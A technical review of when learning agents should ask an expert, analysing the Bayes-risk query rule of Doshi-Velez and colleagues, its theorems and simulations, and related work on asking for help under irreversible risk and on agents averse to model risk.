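The bound often allows a large shortfall. With ξ = 5 and γ = 0.95 it allows 100, which equals the reward for a completed trip in Doshi's wheelchair simulation. With γ = 0.99 it allows 500. A designer who wants a smaller shortfall can set the threshold for asking below the actual query cost. The agent then loses less from its own actions but asks more questions.

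### The published theorem

The bound of ξ / (1 − γ) assumes that the agent computes its expected losses exactly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues allow for a probability δ, at each step, that the estimate fails and the agent takes a bad action. In the worst case, the bad action leads to a trap where the agent receives the lowest possible reward, R_min, forever. Their 2012 theorem gives the agent's expected value V′ a lower limit:

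V′ > η · (V* − ξ / (1 − γ)) + (1 − η) · R_min / (1 − γ)

η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

V* is the value of the optimal policy, and η is the discounted share of steps that the agent can expect to complete before its first failure. At γ = 0.95, a failure probability of δ = 0.05 gives η ≈ 0.49, so less than half the weight is on V*. With δ = 0.001, η is about 0.98, but even this may not be enough if the trap is bad. A trap with a reward of −100 at every step has a total value of −2,000, and the remaining 2 percent weight on it contributes −40 to the bound. The paper points out that most problems have no such trap and that agents will usually do much better than the bound.

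The printed theorem contains two errors. It assumes an action within ξ of the best one "with probability δ", where the proof requires 1 − δ. The equation for the two situations, normal and trapped, also lacks the discount factor. Without it, the value of the trap would equal R_min plus itself, which is impossible unless R_min is zero. The 2008 version includes the discount factor, and solving its equation gives the η above.

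Another problem is that the proof assumes the agent gets the same reward at every normal step. If the reward comes late, the lower limit can be too high. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for its 21st action and nothing before, and any failure traps it at zero. With γ = 0.95, the optimal value is about 36. If δ is 0.05 and ξ is negligible, the formula gives a lower limit of about 17.5. But the robot gets through 21 actions without a failure only 34 percent of the time, so its value is about 12.

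The sum of losses gives a safer version. If no single loss can exceed L, the expected loss at each step is at most ξ + δL, and the expected shortfall is at most (ξ + δL) / (1 − γ). With ξ = 5, γ = 0.95 and losses of at most 44, a failure probability δ of 0.001 raises the limit only from 100 to 101. If a trap can cause a loss of 2,200, the same failure probability raises the limit to 144. A failure probability of 0.05 then raises it to 2,300, which is more than the agent could lose.

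### How many sampled models the proof needs

The failure probability comes from estimating the Bayes risk with a limited number of sampled models. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If n independent numbers all lie in a range of width B, their average exceeds the true mean by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²/B²). To keep this probability below δ, the agent needs

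n = B² / (2ε²) · ln(1/δ)

Suppose the agent accepts an error of 5 with a failure probability of 0.05. If the designer knows that no loss exceeds 44, 116 models are enough. The paper instead calculates the loss bound, B, by assuming the most extreme rewards continue forever. Rewards between −100 and 10 with a discount factor of 0.95 give B = 110 / 0.05 = 2,200, which raises the number of models to about 290,000. For the paper's test problems, the formula gave over 3,000 models, but 50 produced good results in the 2012 tests. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had used 200 for one of the problems in 2008.

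The large gap is partly due to Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the losses and so must hold for the worst distribution within that range. In other ways, the formula underestimates how many models are needed. It covers one action at one moment, and comparing many actions requires a smaller δ for each. It also assumes independent draws, but the sampler builds each model from the last, as the paper acknowledges. Finally, the agent uses the same models until it draws new ones, so if they all omit some danger, its estimates miss that danger at every step in between.

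Approximate solutions to the sampled models add another error, with an upper limit of

2 · (R_max − R_min) · δ_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the highest possible reward and δ_B is the greatest distance between a belief the agent might reach and the nearest one its solver used. With the same rewards and discount factor, this comes to 88,000 · δ_B. To keep the error below 5, every reachable belief would have to lie within 0.00006 of a stored one, and 500 stored beliefs cannot come close to that in a problem with ten states. If the limit on this error exceeds ξ, no number of sampled models satisfies the proof.

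The proof is also missing a factor of two. The lemma limits the *error* in the estimated loss to ξ, but the next step treats this as a limit on the loss itself. An action with an estimated loss just under ξ could have a true expected loss of nearly 2ξ. To fix this, the agent could ask whenever the estimate exceeds ξ/2 and keep the error below ξ/2, which takes four times as many samples if the solutions are exact.

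The good results with 50 models still stand, but the theorem does not cover samples that small, so the support for using them comes from experiments.

### How many questions the agent asks

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also prove that the agent asks only a finite number of questions, even if it runs forever. The proof is short if the number of possible models is finite. The agent asks only when its models disagree about the best action, so each answer contradicts at least one of them, and the agent stops asking once the remaining models agree.

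When rewards can take any value in a range, the query cost ξ limits how finely the agent needs to distinguish them. Changing every reward by at most ε changes the value of a fixed policy by at most ε / (1 − γ), so models whose rewards differ by less than (1 − γ) · ξ can share an adequate policy. The 2008 paper divides the range of each unknown reward into intervals of this width and counts the combinations. In Doshi's simulation with five destinations, the penalties for a wrong trip, a wrong confirmation and an open question had ranges of 980, 19 and 9. With ξ = 5 and γ = 0.95, each interval is 0.25 wide, which gives 3,920 × 76 × 36, or about 10.7 million, combinations. This count is finite, but far larger than the number of questions a person could answer.

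A much smaller limit follows from the condition for asking. When the agent asks, every action has an expected loss above ξ. If no loss exceeds L, every action must be wrong under models with a total probability of more than ξ/L. Whatever the expert answers, then, the agent can rule out at least that share of its belief. The true model survives, so its probability w grows, and ln(1/w) falls by at least ξ/L with each answer. What the agent observes between questions doesn't raise ln(1/w) on average. Since it starts at ln(1/w₀) and cannot go below zero,

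expected number of queries ≤ (L/ξ) · ln(1/w₀)

For 50 equally likely models with L = 44 and ξ = 5, this gives a limit of about 34 questions, compared with 49 from counting eliminations one at a time. If the 10.7 million combinations were equally likely models with losses of up to 1,100, the limit would be about 3,600. The reasoning is a special case of a general result in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026): if some non-negative quantity falls by at least d on average with each query, and does not rise between queries, the expected number of queries is at most its starting value divided by d.

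All these arguments rely on eliminating models, but the agent in the 2012 experiments never eliminates one. It multiplies a model's weight by 0.7 when the model agrees with the expert and by 0.3 when it disagrees, so the original counting proof doesn't apply to this agent. If the expert is always right, a weaker version of the smaller limit still holds, because ln(1/w) falls by at least 4/7 of ξ/L with each question. The limit then rises from 34 questions to 60.

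A fallible expert slows learning further. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the true model and a rival disagree about which is best. A right answer multiplies the ratio of the true model's weight to the rival's by 7/3, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 3/7. If the expert is right 70 percent of the time, evidence for the true model accumulates 40 percent as fast as it would with a perfect expert. At 50 percent it doesn't accumulate, and below that the agent comes to believe the rival.

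The true model must also be among the candidates. Otherwise all the weights can fall low enough to force the agent to ask the expert, and the proof does not limit how often this happens.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a test for estimating how long the questions will continue, meant for analysis and not for use while the agent is running. The test assumes k further interactions whose results leave the agent as uncertain as possible, then draws many beliefs over states uniformly at random and counts how many would still lead to a question. Checking with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 10 percent takes more than 20,000 beliefs, and each check needs a set of solved models. (The procedure's correction factor, 1 − 2(1 − δ), is negative for any small δ, and the intended factor seems to be 1 − 2δ.) Although the test draws beliefs uniformly, an agent may spend most of its time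 at a few beliefs that are far from typical.

### What the averages leave out

The paper notes that all its guarantees hold with respect to the prior, the agent's initial belief over models. For a single model, the protection can be much weaker. No shortfall is negative, so a model with prior probability w can have a shortfall of up to ξ / ((1 − γ) · w) without pushing the average over its limit. With ξ = 5 and γ = 0.95, that is 500 for a model with probability 0.2, and 100,000 for one with probability 0.001. A moderately wrong prior does less damage, since the limit on the average shortfall at most doubles if no model's correct probability is more than twice what the agent assumes.

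The agent can therefore risk a rare disaster without asking the expert. Suppose model 2 has a probability of only 0.001, but the bold action has a loss of 2,000 under it. The action's expected loss is then only about 2, so an agent with a query cost of 5 acts boldly without asking. If a thousand different users each had a wheelchair that acted this way, about one would have the disaster.

Sampling adds a separate problem, because whether the agent asks can depend on which models it happens to draw. A set of 50 models contains no copy of model 2 in 95 percent of draws, and the agent then sees no danger. In the other 5 percent, model 2 usually appears once, with a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.001. The estimated expected loss is then about 40, and the agent asks. With 3,000 models, the chance of missing model 2 falls to 5 percent, but the estimate is usually close to 2, so the agent still acts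 boldly. More samples bring its behaviour closer to that of the exact rule, which also acts boldly despite the risk from model 2.

A risk-neutral designer might accept it too, since asking all thousand users would add up to a loss of 5,000, while the disaster is a loss of 2,000. This comparison depends on the figure of 2,000 being right. If the harm is an injury or a death, there may be no sensible way to measure it on the same scale as the annoyance of being asked a question. Another protection is to give extra weight to models in which the action turns out badly, as CVaR does.

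The expert's reliability affects whether the agent should ask, as well as what it should learn from the answer. In the original example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a perfect answer is worth 8.8. Suppose instead that the expert is right 70 percent of the time and otherwise names the action that is best under the other model. If the agent treats the answer as evidence, it acts boldly after hearing "bold" and moderately after hearing "safe", for an average of 11.24. The answer is then worth 11.24 − 8 = 3.24, so the agent should not give up 5 to get it. An agent that simply obeyed would need an expert who was right at least 82 percent of the time. The 2012 method is inconsistent because it assumes an error rate of 0.3 when it learns from an answer (partly to allow for its own approximate solutions), but none when it decides whether to ask.

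Shihab and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect adviser. Their agent predicts the possible answers, works out what it would do after each, and estimates how much it would gain by asking. It asks only if the estimate minus a margin of error β is at least the price. They prove that the agent never asks when the true gain is less than the price, as long as the true gain is always within β of the estimate. It also loses at most twice the sum of the margins compared with an ideal agent that knows the immediate value of each answer, provided its budget for questions has not run out.

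The experiments used BabyAI, a set of small simulated rooms with written instructions, with language models as advisers. An agent that always asked did worse than one that never asked, because wrong advice overrode a policy that was improving. On one task, an agent that asked selectively did slightly better than the one that never asked, but on the other it did no better. The margin that satisfies the theorem was about 2.14, which was so large that an agent using it never asked. The selective agent used a smaller margin, so the guarantee does not apply to it, as with the sampled models.

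### Asking when mistakes are irreversible

The Bayes-risk rule assigns a permanent disaster a large but finite loss. Later work on asking for help starts from the case of a trap, where no later success can make up for a mistake. Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it has no way to tell which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains that most proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming that the world has no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Methods designed for that setting eventually enter every trap they encounter.

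Kosoy's own result is the closest to the Bayes-risk setting. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds and how an adviser behaves. For a fixed period, it follows the best policy for one hypothesis drawn at random. It takes each action only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Otherwise, it lets the adviser choose. Because the adviser never enters traps, any action the adviser might take is safe.

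A single hypothesis that predicts a loss is enough to make the agent delegate, however small that loss is when multiplied by the hypothesis's probability. But the agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so it is not protected from a trap that exists only under a discarded hypothesis. As the agent plans further ahead, its average regret per step, measured against the best policy, goes to zero. This happens slowly, and halving the bound on regret requires a horizon 16 times as long and about twice as many delegations. Kosoy assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, a state the agent can see, and known rewards. The adviser must be safe and have at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action, but does not have to be good at the task.

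Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case and can defer to a mentor. The agent takes its most probable models of the world, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the highest value under the least favourable of these models, and this value is called its pessimistic value. To decide whether to defer, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's value under that pair exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

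The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, which the designer need not be able to describe. One possible model matches the true one until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the probability of the zero-reward model relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the zero-reward model stays in the agent's set, and any plan that causes E looks worthless. The probability that the agent ever causes E on its own initiative is at most (1 − β) divided by the zero-reward model's initial probability. If that initial probability is 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee that the agent never does so requires β = 0.99999. In the rare-disaster example, an agent with β = 0.95 would consider only model 1 and take the bold action, as the Bayes-risk agent does.

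Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can even do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent comes to favour that one. The proofs assume much less structure than Kosoy's and allow the world to depend on the whole history, but they require the agent's countable list to include the true model and its pessimistic variants. The computation is intractable except with very simple lists, and the performance results give no rate of convergence. The theorem on unprecedented events still allows the mentor to cause them, so it rules out accidents only if the mentor avoids them.

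A Bayesian agent needs an initial belief that includes the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not require this. In their setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T steps. They assume that a mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the distance between them, but they prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if T is large, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section does not help in another. The agent has to guess in most sections, and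 the small risks from these guesses add up.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when catastrophes are impossible. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As T grows, the agent's rate of asking and its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, both go to zero. The agent asks because the situation is unfamiliar, even if it has no model in which something goes wrong, whereas the Bayes-risk agent weighs a disaster by its probability.

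*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward when some actions are irreversible and the agent is never reset. It compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This standard is stricter than the one in Cohen and Hutter's performance result, which compares the two from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent already in a trap can count as equal to the mentor. The proof splits the gap in reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Both stay small if the agent is good at avoiding catastrophe in general.

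The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and over 500,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. If the mentor is mediocre, the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

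An agent with no expert to ask may still be able to abstain from acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can either commit to an action or abstain, when a single commitment can cause unlimited harm. It contains two impossibility results, on when caution is necessary and how far it can help, and a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero if the situations it meets always come from the same distribution. A wheelchair may be able to abstain safely by staying put, but the user then doesn't reach the coffee machine.

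## Simulations of the Bayes-risk rule

The theorems require thousands of sampled models, but working agents use far fewer, so the practical case for the Bayes-risk rule depends on experiments. Most of these are simulations that Doshi, Roy and Pineau published between 2007 and 2012. They give good evidence that an agent learning a new task does better if it can ask an expert. The evidence for the rule's way of ranking actions is weaker and comes mainly from one test in Doshi's thesis.

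### A user with four possible sets of preferences

The smallest test has four candidate models, few enough for a standard solver to find the full Bayesian plan. In Doshi's description, a simulated wheelchair user assigns a penalty of either 100 or 500 to a wrong trip and either 5 or 10 to a wrong confirmation. The user gives no scores, so the dialogue manager can learn the two penalties only through queries.

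Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared three agents on a task of this kind: a full Bayesian planner that could make queries, a full Bayesian planner that could not, and an agent that used the Bayes-risk rule with queries. The median rewards were close, but the results of the two agents with queries varied much less, because those agents made fewer expensive mistakes. The Bayes-risk agent even seemed to do slightly better than the full planner with queries, a difference that Doshi-Velez and colleagues call negligible. (A shortcut can beat the optimal plan for one particular user, though not on average over the belief.)

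The planner without queries did reasonably well because the average penalty made it fairly cautious. Only the rewards are unknown here, and the planner gets no information about them, so its best plan is the same as mean-model planning. The penalty for a wrong trip is equally likely to be 100 or 500, which averages 300. With a reward of 100 for the right place, driving off breaks even when the most likely destination has a probability of 75 percent. The break-even probability is 83 percent for a user whose penalty is 500 and 50 percent for one whose penalty is 100, so the average makes the planner nearly careful enough for the harsh user and too careful for the forgiving one. In Doshi's simulations, queries helped the harsh user by preventing mistakes and helped the forgiving user slightly by avoiding unnecessary questions. When Doshi changed the milder penalty from 100 to 50, the benefit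 of queries grew.

In one easy problem, the rule matched the full Bayesian plan when both could use queries. The comparison did not include a fourth agent that used the rule without queries, which would have shown how good the ranking is by itself. The test also could not be made much larger, because with 48 possible models instead of four, Doshi-Velez and colleagues could no longer get good full Bayesian plans from standard solvers.

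### Agents that ask and agents that do not

For larger problems, the 2008 paper measures how far three agents fell short of the optimal policy for the true model. One was a non-learning agent that kept its first sampled models throughout, and the other two were the passive and active agents described earlier. Each began with 50 to 200 sampled models, depending on the problem. The table gives the average shortfall, so smaller numbers are better.

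| Problem | Active agent | Passive agent | Non-learning agent | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 2 |
| Shuttle | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Gridworld | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 | 26 |
| Hallway | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57 |

The active agent did best in every problem. All three agents ranked their actions by expected loss, so the ranking cannot explain the difference. The active agent did better because it got immediate help from the expert and learned about the model from the expert's answers.

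Learning without an expert brought no gain in this table, and in Gridworld the passive agent's shortfall was three times that of the agent that learned nothing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not explain this. Part of the reason may be that the method they used in 2008 to learn from experience can settle on wrong estimates. The passive agent may also have become more certain of its surroundings while its rewards were still guesses, and so lost the disagreement between models that had kept it careful.

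The agents started with some knowledge of each problem. In Shuttle, their initial beliefs about the transition and observation tables were blurred copies of the true tables, and the possible rewards ranged from the lowest true reward to the highest. Hallway was too large for the active agent to learn, and after 50 repetitions the agent was still asking the expert at nearly every step. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore told the agent which states could follow which, as one might give a robot a map of a new building. The Hallway figures come from this easier version.

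In 2012, Doshi-Velez and colleagues ran a harder set of tests with a new method for drawing models. The six problems ranged from Tiger, with two states, to Follow, with 26. The agent has to learn 30 probabilities and rewards in Tiger and 4,290 in Follow, compared with 10,290 for the real wheelchair. The agents started with 50 models sampled from a flat prior, which treats every possible row of probabilities as equally likely. In Gridworld, which had 25 states in this version, this prior gives each state an average 4 percent chance of coming next, whatever the robot does. Each problem had ten runs of 5,000 interactions, with new models drawn after every 100.

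In most problems, the active agent's average reward stayed fairly steady throughout. At first the expert's answers made up for what the agent did not know, and later it needed fewer of them. By the end of learning it was ahead of the passive agent by 60 in Tiger and 125 in Gridworld. The 2008 table gives gaps of 17.4 and 80.6 (the later paper gives the first as 16.4). Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the new method for drawing models. They may be right, but the flat prior may also have widened the gaps by giving the passive agent a poorer start.

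The results for Shuttle changed in the opposite direction. In the 2008 simulations, the passive agent's shortfall was five times the active agent's, but in the 2012 simulations the passive agent had nearly caught up by the end. The passive agent never learns the rewards, so its initial guesses about them must have been good enough for this task once it knew the probabilities. How much an agent gains from an expert over the long run therefore depends on the problem and on how well the agent learns without one.

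The active agent's performance also dipped occasionally during learning, especially in Shuttle and Bulkhead, where success requires a specific sequence of moves. Doshi-Velez and colleagues could not establish the exact cause, but they suspect that the search for new models got stuck on sets of models that fitted the evidence better than similar sets but were still wrong. These dips would matter in a wheelchair, because a user who has come to trust the chair after a hundred trips is less prepared for a bad one.

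Rough solutions of the sampled models could have caused poor results, so the solver was checked in Gridworld and in a problem called Network. About 200 stored beliefs and 25 rounds of improvement were enough for good performance, while ten beliefs or five rounds gave much lower rewards. The simulations used 500 beliefs and 25 rounds, so the solver was probably adequate. The number of sampled models, which the theorem is about, was not checked in a similar way.

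One of Doshi's earlier simulations shows that the answers to an agent's queries are of little use unless the agent also draws new models. The agent, a dialogue manager, knew how well the recogniser worked but not the user's penalties, which could take any value in a range. When it used both queries and new models, its median reward came close to the optimum within 30 dialogues. Without new models, it did poorly even with queries, because nearly all the weight went to whichever original model was least wrong.

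In Doshi's results, the benefit of queries was harder to see when both the penalties and the recogniser's accuracy were unknown. The agent with queries approached the optimum faster and seemed to make fewer serious mistakes, but the curves were noisy. Doshi and Roy later reported a dramatic benefit in a similar simulation.

### What the scores count

An agent incurs a penalty for each query, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not say in either paper whether the scores include these penalties. The scores in the four-model test probably do, since the full planner treated a query as one more action with a fixed penalty. It is unclear whether the scores in the other tests do.

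Query penalties may not matter much for the 2012 results. Each query carried a penalty of 1, and a task took between 10 and 30 actions under a near-optimal policy, so an agent that asked at every step would have lost about 10 to 30 per task. If the gaps of 60 and 125 are per task, as the 2008 figures are, the active agent would still be ahead after that loss, and by the end of learning it generally asked less often.

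The 2008 results are less secure because the paper does not state the penalty for each query in these problems. Tasks took 7 to 32 actions on average, and the active agent's lead over the better of its two rivals was 13.2 in Tiger, 8.0 in Shuttle, 11.7 in Gridworld and 0.92 in Hallway. With a penalty of 1 per query, frequent queries could have cancelled most or all of the lead in the first three. In Hallway, ten queries with a penalty of 0.1 each would have cancelled the whole lead.

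The scores also count the expert's decisions as the agent's. After a query the agent does what the expert recommends, so an agent that asked at every step would have almost no shortfall, apart from the penalty for asking, even if it never learned anything. A small shortfall is evidence of learning only if the number of queries falls at the same time. It generally did fall in the 2012 tests, which makes them more convincing than the 2008 table. Removing the expert after training would show more directly how well the agent performs without the expert. Comparing the agent with one that asked equally often but at random moments would test whether a large expected loss is a good signal for when to ask.

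The simulated expert, unlike a real user, knew the true model and always answered. The agent allowed for a 30 percent error rate when it learned from the answers, but no simulation included an expert who was wrong that often. The candidate models also always had the right list of states, actions and observations. The tests therefore show that an agent that can query an expert can perform acceptably when the true probabilities and rewards differ from its first guesses. They do not cover a user who wants something the designer left out, or an expert who gives bad advice.

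### The ranking without an expert

The best evidence for the ranking itself comes from a simulation in Doshi's thesis in which no agent could ask for help. The dialogue manager had the correct rewards, including a penalty of 300 for a wrong trip, but only a rough initial estimate of which words it would hear. The actual probabilities were less favorable than that estimate. For one of the five destinations, for example, an unfamiliar word was as likely as the expected one.

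Over 100 runs, Doshi compared the Bayes-risk agent with Medusa, which chooses its actions randomly, and with a hybrid that drew new models as the Bayes-risk agent did but chose its actions as Medusa does. The Bayes-risk agent learned faster than either, came close to the optimal policy, and drove to the wrong place less often than Medusa. The hybrid did about as well as Medusa, so the improvement came from how the agent chose its actions rather than how it drew its models. Doshi and Roy report the same advantage over random choice.

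The comparison is clean, but choosing actions at random is a weak baseline. Given the same models and weights, an agent that does so can never have a smaller expected loss than one that picks the best action. Its only advantage is that it explores more, which is of little use in a dialogue because the agent already learns how well the recogniser works by asking ordinary questions. Doshi gives this as a reason for the rule's success and warns that the rule might do worse elsewhere. An agent that wrongly believed some action's observations were too noisy to be useful might never try that action, and so never discover its mistake.

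The Bayes-risk agent's median reward was higher than that of the optimal policy, but its mean was lower. Doshi concludes that the agent usually did well but occasionally made a large mistake. Skipping a question avoided a penalty of 1, while a wrong trip carried a penalty of 300, so an agent that asked slightly too few questions would score higher in most dialogues but lower on average. The rule was more careful than choosing at random but less careful than a policy based on the true model. This is odd for a rule with a reputation for caution, because one would expect a risk-averse agent to ask too many questions.

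A median can hide such mistakes. If an agent takes its user to the wrong place once in every ten dialogues, a penalty of 300 per mistake lowers the average by 30 but hardly changes the median. The Shuttle learning curves in the 2008 paper show medians, and so do the main results for the dialogue manager that plans with the mean model.

### Learning with the mean model

Doshi and Roy tested that dialogue manager on the five destinations described at the start. Its initial model set the penalty for a wrong trip at 50, when the true penalty was 500, and the recogniser's accuracy on yes-or-no answers at 90 percent, when the true figure was 70. The model also overstated how much the user disliked wrong confirmations (a penalty of 10 instead of 2) and understated how much the user disliked open questions (1 instead of 10). After every dialogue, the manager updated its averages and improved its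 policy.

Over 60 dialogues, the learning dialogue manager's median reward rose towards that of the optimal policy, while a manager that did not learn stayed behind. The curves average 100 trials, or 37 for the slowest version. How thoroughly the manager replanned made little difference to its median reward. Replanning until the values settled took 136 seconds per update, while a version that replanned more thoroughly when an update had reduced its uncertainty about the model took 19 seconds and did about as well. Doshi adds that more thorough planning gave steadier results from run to run.

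So planning with an average model can work, even from a bad starting point, but this manager had a lot of help. The simulated user gave it a numerical score after every action, and a program gave it the user's true destination after each dialogue. Without the true destinations it did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. It also had to make a wrong trip to learn that the penalty for one is 500.

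The agents that used the Bayes-risk rule received no scores. The active ones had an expert to query instead, and the passive ones had neither. These simulations therefore cannot show whether the rule is better than mean-model planning. A fair comparison would give both methods the same initial belief and the same feedback, whether scores or expert answers, but none of these studies made one. Mean-model planning could use queries too, but it would need another signal for when to ask, because a single average model provides no disagreement between models to measure.

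The closest thing to such a trial compares mean-model planning with full Bayesian planning. Doshi allowed three penalties to take a few values each, which made 48 possible sets of preferences, and had the user score every action. The scores quickly ruled out most of these sets, so the planner could start from a rough solution and refine the part it needed. This made a full plan feasible with 48 models, when it had not been with queries alone. With a good initial estimate, mean-model planning reached a median reward of 85 and full Bayesian planning reached 86. With a poor initial estimate, mean-model planning had a median of 26.5 after 120 trials, and the middle half of its results spanned a range of 207, against 16.5 with the good estimate.

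The result fits the example of the manager that always confirms and never discovers that open questions are better. The comparison is not quite even, because the full Bayesian planner started from a correct belief and had the true preferences on its list, while the mean-model planner searched a continuous range. Doshi's next simulation partly addresses this by giving the full planner worse starting beliefs.

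### A pessimistic starting belief

In that simulation, the full Bayesian planner started from one of three beliefs about the user. The first was correct, the second spread its weight evenly over the possible preferences, and the third put most of its weight on harsh penalties. All three led to the same performance in the end. In the first few dialogues, the even belief led to a dip in reward, while the pessimistic one did about as well as the correct one.

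Doshi and Roy explain that the pessimistic planner is careful not to do the wrong thing, and that the actions that help it learn about the user, mostly questions, carry small penalties. Where the safe actions are uninformative, pessimism could keep an agent from ever correcting its belief. Here the planner could also learn fairly soon from the user's scores whether it was being too careful. The four-model test had no user scores, so the manager without queries could not learn that its user was forgiving.

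This is probably the clearest case in these studies of caution protecting an agent while it learns, but the agent does not use the Bayes-risk rule. Its planner is risk-neutral and looks many steps ahead. All its caution comes from its initial belief, which a designer can set without changing how the agent ranks its actions. A pessimistic belief should also make a Bayes-risk agent more careful, since it would give harsh models more weight in its averages, but Doshi and Roy did not run the comparison with the rule.

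### Later work

Independent replications of the 2008 and 2012 tests are hard to find. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the rule as an alternative to planning with counts included in the state and call its view of uncertainty myopic.

Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning*, apply the ranking outside robotics, to maintaining Swiss railway track. The hidden state is the condition of the ground beneath the track, and the observations come from measuring vehicles that record how smooth the rails are. From these records they infer a distribution of transition and observation probabilities instead of a single estimate. They then choose the action with the highest action value averaged over that distribution, which is the Bayes-risk rule without queries. Building the belief over models from real records is an advance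 on the earlier simulations, where the designer either guessed it or derived it from the answer.

Arcieri and colleagues call the resulting policy robust to model uncertainty because it maximises the expected value over all plausible parameters, even if it is not the best policy for any particular parameter values. But it may still perform unacceptably if the track deteriorates unusually fast or if the inferred distribution is wrong.

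## Simulations of agents that are averse to model risk

Aversion to model risk should help when the true model is unusually bad or the belief over models is wrong, but it lowers the average reward when the belief is right. Several groups have measured these effects in simulations by varying the degree of aversion, but none tested the Bayes-risk rule itself. Most of their agents compare whole plans instead of single actions, so they do not share the rule's assumption that the model will soon be known.

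### Two pulls and fifteen kinds of patient

Sharma and colleagues built a planner in which an imaginary adversary reweights the agent's belief over models. They first tried it on a small problem in which the agent chooses twice among four actions. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to model 1 and 0.4 to model 2.

| Action | Average reward, model 1 | Average reward, model 2 | Does one try reveal the model? |
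|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Partly |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Partly |

Under a given model, actions 1 and 2 each give a fixed reward. Actions 3 and 4 give either 1 or −1, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse, so a single result leaves some doubt about which model is correct.

These figures are enough to work out the best plans by hand. A risk-neutral agent starts with action 2, learns which model is true, and then takes action 3 or 4 accordingly. It earns 1.1 under model 1 and 0.1 under model 2, for an average of 0.70. Starting with action 1 is safer and earns 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the model. An agent that uses CVaR with α below about 0.73 mixes the two plans, starting with action 1 ten times out of eleven, and earns about 0.55 on average under either model. This is 0.15, or about a fifth, less than the risk-neutral agent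 expects to earn. The cautious plan is better if the true probability of model 2 is above 0.55, rather than the 0.4 the agent assumed.

In the simulations too, lowering α reduced the reward under the stated belief and raised the reward under the worse model. When Sharma and colleagues moved the true probabilities away from the agent's belief in the harmful direction, the cautious policies lost less.

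The Bayes-risk rule would do badly on this problem. It evaluates action 3 as if the agent would know the true model afterwards, which gives 1.2 under model 1 and 0 under model 2. The average of 0.72 is the highest of the four, so the rule starts with action 3. But one result of 1 or −1 isn't enough to identify the true model, and the agent earns only 0.48 on average. Planning ahead correctly would earn it 0.22 more here, which is more than the total it loses by being cautious.

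In the larger test, a patient's health has 20 levels, from 0 (death) to 19, and starts at level 3. Each of three treatments can raise or lower health by up to three levels, so one bad choice can be fatal. There are 15 possible response profiles, generated at random. The agent gives the first a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054. The reward increases by 0.05 for each level of health, death has a penalty of 2, and the planner looks four treatments ahead. Sharma and colleagues ran the planner 500 times for each setting of α.

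With α = 1, which is risk-neutral, the agent earned the most when its belief was right, but its reward fell quickly as the true frequencies moved away from that belief. With α = 0.2, the agent earned less when its belief was right, but its reward was much less sensitive to errors in the belief. Sharma and colleagues recommend the middle setting, α = 0.6, at which the agent earned only slightly less than the risk-neutral agent when the belief was right and lost less when it was wrong. At that setting, the adversary can raise the probability of a rare profile from 0.054 to at most about 0.09, compared with 0.27 at α = 0.2.

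Another simulated agent maximised an exponential function of the reward. It was somewhat less sensitive to a wrong belief than the risk-neutral agent, but its average reward was lower whichever frequencies were true. This agent applied the exponential to the reward itself, so it guarded against chance within a model as well as uncertainty about the model. The smooth rule described earlier applies the exponential to the expected result under each model, so this result does not count against it.

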